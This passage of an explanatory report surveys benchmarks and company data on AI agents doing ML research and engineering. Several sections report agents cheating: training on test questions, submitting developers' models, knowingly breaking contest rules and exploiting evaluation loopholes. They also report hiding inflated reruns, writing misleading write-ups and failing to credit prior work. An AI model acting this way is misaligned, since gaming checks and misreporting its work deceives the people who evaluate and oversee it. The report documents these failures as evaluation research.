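The second figure overstates what the lessons contributed. Kim and colleagues reran only the 13 competitions that HASTE had failed, so the total could rise but not fall. If each rerun had a one-in-five chance of a medal without any lessons, luck would add 2.6 medals on average. HASTE gained eight, so luck is unlikely to explain them all. The team left out lessons marked as specific to one competition, but HASTE could still have used general lessons from its first attempt at the same competition. The 77.3% also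 comes from a single campaign.

In a separate test on eight competitions, HASTE won medals in all eight when it loaded only relevant lessons, but in five when it loaded either no lessons or all 159 at once. This suggests that irrelevant advice can cancel out the benefit of good advice. However, some of the relevant lessons came from earlier attempts at the same competitions, and Kim and colleagues found that these helped most on the harder tasks.

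Live competitions would remove most of these doubts, because nobody has yet published solutions to them that an agent could remember or find. All the medal rates above come from finished competitions.

Even a live competition would leave out much of an engineer's job. The Decoder reports that OpenAI acknowledges its benchmark has clearly defined problems, clean datasets and simple metrics, which real work often lacks. Kaggle's organizers have done much of the data work and decided what to predict and how to score it before the agent starts.

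### People and agents with equal time

METR's RE-Bench, published in 2024, compared people and agents on the same seven research engineering tasks, such as speeding up GPU code and fine-tuning a language model. It compared their scores at equal amounts of working time, which Kaggle leaderboards do not record. The 61 human experts made 71 attempts of up to eight hours each. With two hours in total, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents wrote and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as people, but gained less from extra time.

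The agents in that comparison used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, so the scores are out of date. METR later combined RE-Bench with other tasks that people had been timed on, to track how long a task agents can complete. According to *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), extending that trend from 2025 implies that AI could automate month-long software tasks within five years.

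Later harnesses make better use of long runs. On a set of representative MLE-bench tasks, Du and colleagues found that a basic tree search leveled off after beating about 70% of human entrants, while MLEvolve kept improving over its 12-hour run and ended ahead of 98%. They did not test people on the same tasks for 12 hours, so the result does not show whether agents now gain as much from extra time as experts do.

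### Training a language model in ten hours

A newly trained language model, called a base model, can continue a text but is poor at following instructions. Post-training turns it into a useful assistant. Rank and colleagues gave agents ten hours on one H100 GPU to post-train a base model. The agents had internet access but were given no training data or starting code. Each run paired one of four base models (1.7 to 4 billion weights) with one of seven tests covering mathematics, science, coding, tool use, creative writing and health advice. The agents could use any method, but could not train on the test questions or submit a different model.

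In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 trained a base model from Google's Gemma 3 family to do better on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. The base model had solved none of the first 20 problems it tried. The agent found a public set of coding exercises, wrote a filter to remove the test problems, and started training on 203,178 examples. This would have taken almost 15 hours, but it timed out after nearly six, when it was 38% complete. With four hours left, the agent switched to 20,000 examples and fixed a missing file, and the trained model scored 28.7%. A last training run on 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. The whole attempt cost $4.62 in language model fees. Estimating the training time first would have saved more than half of the time allowed.

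To combine the seven tests, Rank and colleagues give each one a weight proportional to

1 / (score of the makers' own version − score of the base model)

so tests on which professional post-training gains less count for more. A set of hard competition mathematics problems counts about three times as much as the test of tool use. The table includes later results from *TrainExplorer* (2026), a harness built for this kind of work.

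| Model or agent | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| Base models | 7.5% |
| Base models with a few worked examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, best agent in the original study | 23.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2% |
| TrainExplorer with GLM-5.2 | 39.0% |
| The makers' own versions | 51.1% |

The second row matters because a base model often fails by answering in the wrong format, and a few examples in the prompt fix much of that without any training. Measured from that row's 18.1%, Opus 4.6 closed about 15% of the gap to the makers' versions, while TrainExplorer closed 63%.

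Most agents in the original study chose the simplest method, training on examples of good answers, and then spent their time on data and settings. TrainExplorer is a harness designed to get agents to try a wider range of methods. It draws up a list of options from more than 300 papers before training begins, then changes one part of the process at a time so that the agent can tell what caused a gain. The same language model scored 31.7% in Claude Code, a general coding harness, and 7.3 points higher in TrainExplorer. The developers chose the papers to match the seven types of test, so some of that advantage might disappear on other tasks. The benchmark rewards any method that raises the score, whereas AI4AI-Bench tests whether agents can improve how models learn.

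Agents have produced versions of models that beat the developers' own on individual tests. GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought the Gemma model to 89% on the tool-use test, against 67% for Google's version, and an agent raised a Hugging Face model to 91%, against 84%. Rank and colleagues also count a 33% to 31% result on a science test as a win, but that test has only 448 questions, so each score has a sampling error of about two points and the difference could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for tool use, where by November 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% across all four base models, compared with 85% for the developers' versions.

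The agents achieved these wins with much less computing power than companies use, but they also had a much easier goal. Each agent prepared its model for one test, while the companies' own versions have to chat, reason, write code and refuse harmful requests. The benchmark does not check whether the agent's model became worse at other tasks.

### Agents that broke the rules

Rank and colleagues used a language model to check each run for cheating, and replaced the score of any run it caught with the base model's score. In an extended round of tests, it flagged 23 violations by five agents. Some agents trained on the test questions or on lightly disguised copies. One gave up on training and submitted the makers' own trained version of the model. Another noted that it was not allowed to use a paid model to produce training data, then did so about five hours later, probably because the rule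 was no longer in its memory.

Some violations may have been mistakes. The tool-use test is available online in a file labeled as training data, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the agent that scored 89%, repeatedly trained on that file in other runs. Other cases are hard to explain as mistakes. For example, one agent renamed functions from the test problems and left the rest unchanged.

Opus 4.6 had the best score in the study and the most violations, with 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with no violations, so the link between skill and cheating is weak in this small group. The inspection can also miss violations, which would make an agent's average too high. Private test questions would prevent the most common kind of cheating, but PostTrainBench uses public tests and gives agents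 internet access.

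## Tests of whether agents can improve how models learn

PostTrainBench gives an agent as much credit for finding better training data as for inventing a better way to train. A new training method can be more valuable to AI research because it can help every later model. Three studies published between August and October 2026 tested whether agents can make such advances. In all three, the agents could write code and run experiments but made little progress on the research itself. Yet in April, agents at Anthropic had far outperformed two human researchers at improving a training method.

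### Where tuning ends

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a hyperparameter as a number that the training algorithm takes as given. An algorithmic change rewrites the algorithm itself, for example the loss or the rule that updates the weights. An engineer who doubles the rate of weight decay is tuning a hyperparameter, while one who makes weight decay apply only to weights that the gradient is also shrinking is changing the algorithm. The size of the edit does not matter, since a one-line edit can replace an update rule and a thousand-line edit can leave it unchanged.

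Chi and colleagues sort the changes that agents make into eight kinds:

| Changes to how the run goes | Changes to how the model learns |
|---|---|
| How long it trains and how often it saves | The loss |
| Hyperparameters, such as the learning rate | The supervision, such as a new source of correct answers |
| Which saved version of the model to keep | The update rule |
| How many weights to train, and where | The training data |

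The last entry on the right is debatable, because elsewhere in the paper Chi and colleagues treat work on data as separate from algorithm design. But only 21 submissions changed the data, so moving that entry would not change the results much.

### Ten repositories and a hidden test

AI4AI-Bench, released in August 2026, consists of ten research repositories, each with the code for a different type of training algorithm. An agent gets four hours on one B300 GPU to improve the algorithm. It can edit any of the code, train models and check its progress with a quick test as often as it likes. The organizers then keep only the source code, run it from scratch for up to 12 hours, and score the resulting model with an evaluator that the agent could not use. They also run the original code under the same conditions, so any difference comes from the agent's edits or from chance.

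This design blocks several of the shortcuts described earlier. An agent cannot submit somebody else's trained model, because no weights carry over, and it cannot keep the luckiest of its own training runs. However, the quick and final tests are not fully separate in one task, where the agent combines image classifiers and its quick test uses 2,000 of the 10,000 images in the final test.

Chi and colleagues tested six language models: three versions of GPT-5.6 in the Codex harness, and Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 in Claude Code. They ran most of the models at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts. They ran each of the 29 resulting configurations once on each of the ten tasks.

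The tasks use different measures, so the team converts every result to a common scale. Let x be the agent's result, b the result of the original method, z the result of a model that knows nothing about the task, and t the best value the measure can take. One task uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, and there the team takes the logarithm of each value first. Then

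score = 0.1 × (x − z) / (b − z), if x is no better than b

score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (x − b) / (t − b), if x is better than b

A score of 0.1 means the agent only matched the method already in the repository, and 1.0 means a perfect result. In one task, the original method produced a model that followed 42.4% of a set of instructions, and the best submission raised that figure to 62.2%. This closed 34% of the gap to 100%, which gives a score of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.34 = 0.41.

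| Task | Original method | Best of 29 attempts | Optimum | Score of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving Sokoban puzzles | 17.0% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Generating attractive images (automatic rating) | 5.84 | 17.7 | 23.23 | 0.71 |
| Pruning a language model (perplexity, lower is better) | 53.4 | 13.0 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Following instructions | 42.4% | 62.2% | 100% | 0.41 |
| Forgetting selected data (balanced score) | 0.887 | 1.03 | 2.08 | 0.21 |
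| Judging which answer is better | 74.9 | 77.1 | 100 | 0.18 |
| Averaging 72 image classifiers | 68.6% | 70.1% | 100% | 0.14 |
| Generating molecules (loss, lower is better) | 65.8 | 63.7 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Competition mathematics | 43.6% | 44.9% | 100% | 0.12 |
| Writing code | 12.7% | 13.8% | 100% | 0.11 |

Each figure in the third column is the best of up to 29 single attempts, so the small gains in the lower rows may be partly luck. In the second row, the same automatic rating of attractiveness is used as both the training reward and the final score, so a model can score well by exploiting quirks in the rating.

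### How to read an average of 0.166

Across all 290 attempts, the mean score was 0.166, which is about 7% of the way from the original method to the optimum. The best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250, or 17% of the way.

These figures look low partly because some of the optimums are out of reach. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a language model is choosing between at each step, so reaching the optimum of 1 would mean predicting every token of ordinary text with certainty. A loss of 0 on the molecules is mathematically impossible, because the model would have to give each of many different test molecules a probability of 1. The agents that averaged image classifiers had 72 networks to combine, and the best was right about 69% of the time in one agent's own test. Nothing suggests that any combination of them could approach 100%. Even a brilliant researcher would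 get a low score on these tasks. Chi and colleagues tested no people, so the benchmark cannot show whether the agents did better or worse than an expert would have in four hours.

The agents also often fell short of the original methods, and this comparison does not depend on the optimum. Of the 290 attempts, 124 scored below 0.1, meaning they made the method worse or returned nothing usable. The scale limits the penalty for these failures, since an attempt can score at most 0.1 below the original method but up to 0.9 above it. Two tasks, Sokoban and pruning, account for most of the improvement. Scores on the other eight average about 0.12.

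### Most agents never changed how the model learns

Chi and colleagues had a language model read the code changes in 280 submissions, all except those from Kimi K3, and sort them into the eight kinds. It found no change it could classify in 17 of them. Of the other 263, more than half (141) changed only run settings such as running time and learning rate, although the agents had been told to improve the training. The remaining 122 changed how the model learns, usually along with some settings.

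Submissions that changed how the model learns averaged 0.226, against 0.126 for the rest. The gap is more than four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Without Sokoban, the gap shrinks to 0.182 against 0.128. But the better models also changed the learning method more often, and they might have scored higher whatever they changed. Chi and colleagues therefore do not claim that these changes caused the whole difference.

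Reasoning effort gives slightly better evidence, because the team chose it, not the agents. From the lowest level to the highest, the share of submissions that changed how the model learns rose from 8% to 64%, and the mean score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. But extra effort also had other benefits. The typical agent in Codex tested its work 4 times at the lowest level and 16 times at the highest. Agents at low effort were also more likely to produce no model, with 12 of the 19 such failures coming from the two lowest levels.

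The most successful algorithmic changes used known techniques. In Sokoban, a game where the player pushes boxes onto targets, the original method trained a language model by trial and error. The submissions with perfect scores generated puzzles, used a solver to compute the best move at every step, and trained the model to copy those moves. Changing the learning rate would hardly have had the same effect, but learning from a solver is a standard idea and works only where somebody can write a solver.

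In the pruning task, the original method removes about 70% of a language model's weights in a single pass. In one submission, an agent changed the rule for choosing the weights and then trained the smaller model to imitate the original model, which cut the perplexity from 53.4 to about 13. Part of this gain came from extra computing time, since the original method does no training. The same agent had earlier got an implausibly high perplexity of 572, which it traced to a bug that overwrote the inputs to the first layer. Another agent, working on the image classifiers, cut the time to test one combination from about 190 seconds to 0.38. It could then compare five methods, and its own optimized weights tied with a known greedy selection method.

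Chi and colleagues conclude that today's agents recover a competent standard method instead of designing something better. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from agents' solutions to another set of AI optimization tasks. After a manual review, only three solutions (1.2%) counted as novel, and those reframed a particular task without introducing a new basic technique. About five times as many, sixteen (6.3%), exploited a loophole in the evaluation.

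### Matching a discovery that people had made

InnovationEval, which Owen and Bye published in October 2026, avoids the problem of unreachable optimums by using a target that people had already reached. The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each agent received a strong existing training method, 3,000 GPU-hours and instructions to invent something better, with no access to the internet. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5, the two models in the main test, had seen the SDPO paper in training. Their results are a share of the human gain:

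share = (agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score)

Fable 5 found no real improvement. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of training time and excluded gains that came from outside the proposed method, the share fell to 15%. Even this improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to.

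Sol covered 15% of the distance to a published result. Claude Opus 5 averaged a similar 17% on AI4AI-Bench, but its targets were results that may be impossible to achieve.

In the transcripts, both models recognized that their near-identical reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of its measures, and Sol did not mention them. Owen and Bye could not tell whether this was deliberate cheating, real confusion or incoherent behavior.

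The write-ups were also misleading because they described the new methods in detail, although those methods contributed little, and barely acknowledged earlier work that the models had used in their reasoning. Few individual statements were false, but someone who read only the write-up would have thought that the research had succeeded. Checking for this takes some of the time that an automated researcher is supposed to save.

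Newer models came out before Owen and Bye had finished, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. This made the task easier, because the models no longer had to think of the idea:

- GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by starting from a partial version of SDPO. It did not credit the method, although it had searched the code for the name.
- Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several unsuccessful experiments.
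- Fable 5 did the task again with the text of the paper in front of it.

None of them matched the published result. Owen and Bye conclude that both having an idea and carrying it out are bottlenecks. This qualifies the view that agents already handle the engineering and lack only ideas. Putting a training method into practice takes many small decisions, including how long to persist when early experiments fail.

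InnovationEval has so far used a single paper, and the comparison is a hard one. Researchers publish the methods that worked, so SDPO stands for a successful project and not for an average one. Many people with 3,000 GPU-hours would also have failed to match it. The test shows that these agents could not reliably replace whoever makes such discoveries, but not that they were worse than a typical researcher. There is also some doubt about Fable 5's part in it, because Anthropic deliberately limited that model's abilities in advanced AI research, according to Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

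### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues took the central research questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to the 2026 NeurIPS conference and asked an agent to write its own paper on each, without giving it a score to improve. The original researchers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. Kirgis's team calls this a shadow evaluation. The agents could use the internet, but they could not look up the answers because the original papers were not yet public.

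One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a pretrained tabular model, such as TabPFN, is given data unlike its training data. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. For each paper, it had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 for language model calls, and GPU time for experiments.

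The original researchers rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the one on personas scored 2 and the one on tabular models scored 1. The researchers found the experiments poorly motivated, the conclusions unsupported and the writing hard to follow.

The agents did much better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashed GPU machines and produced complete papers. People had to fix one bug in the harness, and later asked for a more readable draft. Before the experiment, 11 collaborators answered a question about likely failures, and 9 of them expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews, and they noted that the agents' first ideas resembled their own early approaches.

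The agents went wrong in deciding what to do with those ideas. On the personas question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. On the tabular question, the agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, after small, inconclusive experiments. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this "a huge leap", since a few failed attempts cannot show that every attempt must fail. The agent had about 110 hours left but never resumed its search for a detector.

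The agents also did not make good use of the warnings they received. One part of the system reviewed each draft as a conference referee would, and it never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds. It raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half of their language model budget unspent.

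Unlike Owen and Bye, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, possibly because the task had no single score to raise. The agents usually began with attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence was poor. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each case.

However, honest reporting on two questions may not be typical. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents each write 15 follow-ups to scientific papers, in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. Scientists proposed the directions and set the conditions for success. None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work that nobody had done or gave figures that contradicted the records. The check is strict, since one fault fails a paper. GPT-6 Astra passed the check on 11 of its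 15 papers, while six of the nine agents never passed it. But GPT-6 Astra also did the grading, so its result is less certain than the others.

### How far two cases can go

Kirgis and colleagues used only two research questions, so they can show that a capable agent failed in these cases, but not how often agents fail. The reviewers are coauthors of the evaluation. They had already answered the same questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which they disclose as a possible bias.

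Outsiders can use the released material to judge one of the two papers for themselves. Reviewer bias seems unlikely to fully explain the rejections, since the system's own reviews also rejected the drafts, though less harshly. But those reviews are weak evidence, because the agents produced no good paper to test whether the automatic reviewer would recognize one. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team's plain-language account, reports that members spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs but still disagree about whether the main fault was a lack of creativity, poor judgment or a habit of sticking with the first approach.

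The instructions may have contributed to the failures. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had made no progress, which may have pushed them toward writing up a negative result. The original researchers also had months to work on their questions, but more time might not have helped the agents much, since they stopped early with money left.

The team repeated the tabular question with a different harness and model, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and many of the same faults appeared. This agent spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly. It improved on the earlier attempt in one respect, by finding a real dataset in which the data had shifted. The earlier agent had relied mainly on artificial shifts.

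### Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment

The experiment that Anthropic reported in April 2026 was about training a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. This is a stand-in for a future problem, in which people may have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model makes mistakes, and a strong model that copies its answers may learn the mistakes too. Researchers measure success by the share of the performance gap that a training method recovers:

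gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

Here the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the weak teacher gets 60% of the questions right and the ceiling is 80%, a student scores 64.6% when the method recovers 23% of the gap and 79.4% when it recovers 97%.

In Anthropic's experiment, two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap, and a group of agents working in parallel recovered 97%. The agents did much better than one would expect from any of the later studies. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring metric, and the agents' methods transferred poorly to Anthropic's production models.

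### Why the results differ

| Test | What people fixed in advance | Yardstick | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI4AI-Bench | Original method and measure | Best possible value of the measure | 17% of the distance, for the best model |
| InnovationEval | Baseline method and measures | A published method | 15% of its gain, for the best agent |
| Shadow evaluations | Research question | Reviews by the original researchers | 2 and 1 out of 6 |
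| Anthropic's experiment | Problem and score | Training on correct answers | 97% of the gap, against 23% for two researchers |

In Anthropic's experiment, agents could try a method, read the score and decide what to do next. In the shadow evaluations, by contrast, agents had to decide what would count as evidence, which data to use and when a negative result was convincing, and they made most of their serious mistakes in those decisions. Kirgis and colleagues classify Anthropic's experiment, like Karpathy's autoresearch, as a task that a program can score.

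A fixed score cannot be the whole explanation, because the agents in InnovationEval had one too. The room for improvement probably also mattered. Anthropic's two researchers had left 77% of the gap open, whereas Owen and Bye started their agents from a strong baseline and compared them with a method good enough to publish. Results from AI4AI-Bench suggest that this can make a large difference. The same kinds of agent gained about one point on competition mathematics but raised the share of solved Sokoban puzzles from 17% to 100%, because a known technique happened to suit the puzzles far better than the original method did. How much progress the agents appeared to make therefore depended heavily on which task was tested.

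The studies also count different gains. Owen and Bye subtracted improvements that came from lucky reruns or slower training. Anthropic's 97% measures success on the problem the agents worked on, and the poor transfer suggests that their methods partly depended on that setting. A training method is valuable mainly because it can be reused, and by that standard Anthropic's result is closer to the others than 97% and 15% suggest.

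Contests to train a small model quickly confirm that agents can change training methods when they have a quick, exact score to guide them. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents compete to train a small language model to a set loss in as few steps as possible. The winning changes were mostly to the training algorithm, such as limiting the size of weights and updates, and averaging the weights near the end of training. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that in a similar contest on CIFAR-10, the agent Fable cut the training time from 1.98 to 1.828 seconds with a new way to shrink the images. It also broke the contest's rules, sometimes knowingly, so people had to regrade much of its work.

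Such successes are hard to compare with human work, and published reports favor them, as METR warns. The three later studies are less selective because they also report failed attempts, but all three are slightly behind the latest models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including those two, on Epoch AI's own work in November, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the shadow evaluations on more papers with stronger models.

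## What companies report from their own use

AI companies can watch agents do real work every day, while outside evaluators can test them on only a few tasks. Google has published measured gains from its tuning software, most of them modest. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published much larger figures about their agents, but most of these measure activity or staff opinions. The most thorough outside estimate is that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as they used to, probably mostly because of AI.

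### Vizier and AlphaEvolve

Google runs search algorithms as a shared internal service called Vizier, which Daniel Golovin and colleagues described in 2017. An engineer defines a search space and a metric, and training programs on any number of machines then request settings to try and return their scores. Vizier stores every trial, so a search can continue after a machine crashes. In 2017, its default method for searches of up to about a thousand trials was a form of Bayesian optimization. It can also stop a trial early if its best score so far is worse than the median of earlier trials' average scores up to the same step. Google researchers wrote in 2024 that Vizier had performed millions of optimizations. The service needs no information about how a system works to tune it, and Google staff once used it to improve a cookie recipe, with tasters' ratings as the score.

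Vizier chooses values from a space that a person has defined. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches over code. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which is code that scores any version of the program. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It picks earlier versions from a database, favoring high scores but keeping some variety.
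2. It shows them to a Gemini language model, which proposes changes to the code.
3. The evaluator runs the new version and scores it, starting with easy tests so that bad versions fail quickly.
4. AlphaEvolve adds the new version and its score to the database.

Karpathy's agent kept only its best script, whereas AlphaEvolve can return to versions that once seemed inferior. In both loops, a bad idea wastes little more than the time it takes to test it.

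Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to speed up Gemini's training. A chip multiplies large matrices in small tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule that picks the size. The team scored candidate rules on half of the shapes its engineers use and tested the final rule on the other half. The multiplication code ran 23% faster on average than with the rule experts had written, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%.

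The two figures differ because the multiplication code is only one part of training. If a step takes a share f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, then

new time / old time = (1 − f) + f/s

By Amdahl's law, a 1% saving from making a step 1.23 times as fast implies that the step took up about 5% of training time, so training would be only about 5% shorter even if the step took no time. A 1% saving is still valuable on a run that occupies thousands of chips for months. Google DeepMind also reported that AlphaEvolve reduced the engineering work on such code from months to days, and that a scheduling rule it found recovered 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide.

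OpenAI has reported a similar gain. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort*, the company says GPT-5.6 Sol helped improve the software that delivers its models to users, which cut the cost of that service by 20%. It is unclear from the word "helped" how much of the work the model did. The speed-ups at both companies make existing computations cheaper without changing how a model learns, and engineers can verify them by running the old and new code side by side.

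### Anthropic's tests of speed and judgment

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a test that the company runs on every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

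A speed-up like 52 times depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, because separate improvements multiply. Four independent fixes that each make the code 2.7 times as fast together make it about 53 times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading the result as a speed-up of real training, and considers the comparisons between models and with a person more informative. Those comparisons show a large advance in one kind of engineering, but not how fast a person could make the code in a week. In METR's RE-Bench, people gained more from extra time than the agents of 2024 did.

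Anthropic also tried to measure research judgment. It searched real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers used Claude to investigate problems, and found 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. It gave various Claude models the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the proposal was better than the researcher's choice. It rated the proposal better 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview. The increase is slightly more than twice its standard error if the two results are treated as independent, so it is probably real.

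The 64% does not mean that the model has better judgment than the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when they had gone astray. On another 127 moments, when the person's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time. Suppose that every decision belongs to one of these two groups, and that a share p belongs to the first. The model then wins

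0.64p + 0.20(1 − p)

of all comparisons, which exceeds one half only if p is above 68%. Researchers would have to go astray in more than two thirds of their decisions before the model came out ahead overall.

In the second set of moments, the Claude judge preferred the person's choice 80% of the time, so it did not always favor Claude. But the judge knew only how the person's choice had turned out. Nobody carried out the model's suggestions, so some that looked better might also have failed.

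In September, Anthropic added a broader measure that rates its research and engineering work on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude reached level 4 for 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. At that level, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude collaborated or led in more than 90% of the work, but Anthropic found no area in which it worked fully autonomously. Anthropic based these ratings on Slack messages and other internal records, so the 26% depends on how well those records describe the work and on how the company divides it into tasks.

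### What OpenAI counts

In a September 2026 account of its research, OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. OpenAI calculates this figure by dividing the agents' total running time into eight-hour days. An agent that spends eight hours on an approach that fails adds a full workday, and so do four agents that each spend two hours on the same question. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the figure as more than three days of research output, but it measures only how long the agents ran.

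The number of experiments per researcher also reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. Agents probably contributed, since they can write and launch experiments. But the company's computing power also grew significantly over the same period, which would allow more experiments even without agents. OpenAI acknowledges this and doesn't try to separate the two causes. More experiments also don't necessarily lead to more discoveries, since an agent could launch 30 nearly identical training runs overnight and researchers may learn nothing from them.

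High-level planning made up very little of the text that agents produced. This suggests that researchers kept most planning for themselves, though share of text is a poor measure of importance. A one-sentence decision to abandon an approach can determine what everyone does for a month, while the code for one experiment may run to thousands of lines.

Over the previous six months, researchers also had to intervene at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Brief corrections and major rescues both count as interventions. OpenAI had an AI classify the sessions and left out those with an uncertain outcome, which makes the success rates harder to interpret.

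In a November update, OpenAI reported how often agents succeeded on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. It varied widely by type of work:

| Task | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
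| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that serve models | 25% |

The first row covers the "babysitting" of long runs that Owen's interviewees described in 2024, so agents can now do much of one tedious part of tuning. They are far less reliable at setting up a run. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the update, relays OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. The agents improved by more than the figures suggest if people kept the hardest tasks for themselves in March and delegated them in October, and by less if people learned to delegate what agents do well. The same report says agent time had grown to 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, and that staff still credited people with most of the key ideas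 behind the company's latest models.

### Self-estimates and timed work

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how their output with Mythos Preview compared with what it would have been without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought the question through and developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

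The best evidence of such overestimation comes from a randomized trial that Joel Becker and colleagues at METR published in 2025. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the abstract. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. They were allowed to use AI on a random selection of the tasks. They took 19% longer with AI, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed that it had cut it by 20%.

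The programmers in the trial therefore felt 1.25 times as fast while working at 0.84 times their usual speed, overestimating their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their fourfold gain would be about 2.7-fold. But the trial used the tools of early 2025, which were much weaker, on projects that the programmers already knew thoroughly. It is good evidence that people can misjudge even whether the tools speed them up or slow them down, but its results can't be used to correct a later survey.

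In a February 2026 update to this result, METR reported that newly recruited programmers took about 4% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 15% less to 9% more. METR believes this understates the benefit because a growing number of programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, which lowers the measured benefit if they are the ones AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. It now thinks AI speeds programmers up more than in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

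Speed on a task is also different from value, and a METR survey in May 2026 asked about the two separately. Anthropic reports that in April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic lists this among work that would not have happened otherwise, so the fixes were useful but did not save the company four years of labor it would have paid for.

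OpenAI gauged the value of coding agents indirectly, by asking 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep the best agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team's output were proportional to its headcount, 60 people with agents would produce as much as 100 without them, so agents would multiply each person's output by about 1.7. This is a crude calculation from a hypothetical question, but the result is much lower than the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, even though the OpenAI staff answered several months later, when they had stronger agents.

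### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80% of it. The company says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the increase still implies that coding agents more than doubled the effective output of a typical Anthropic researcher.

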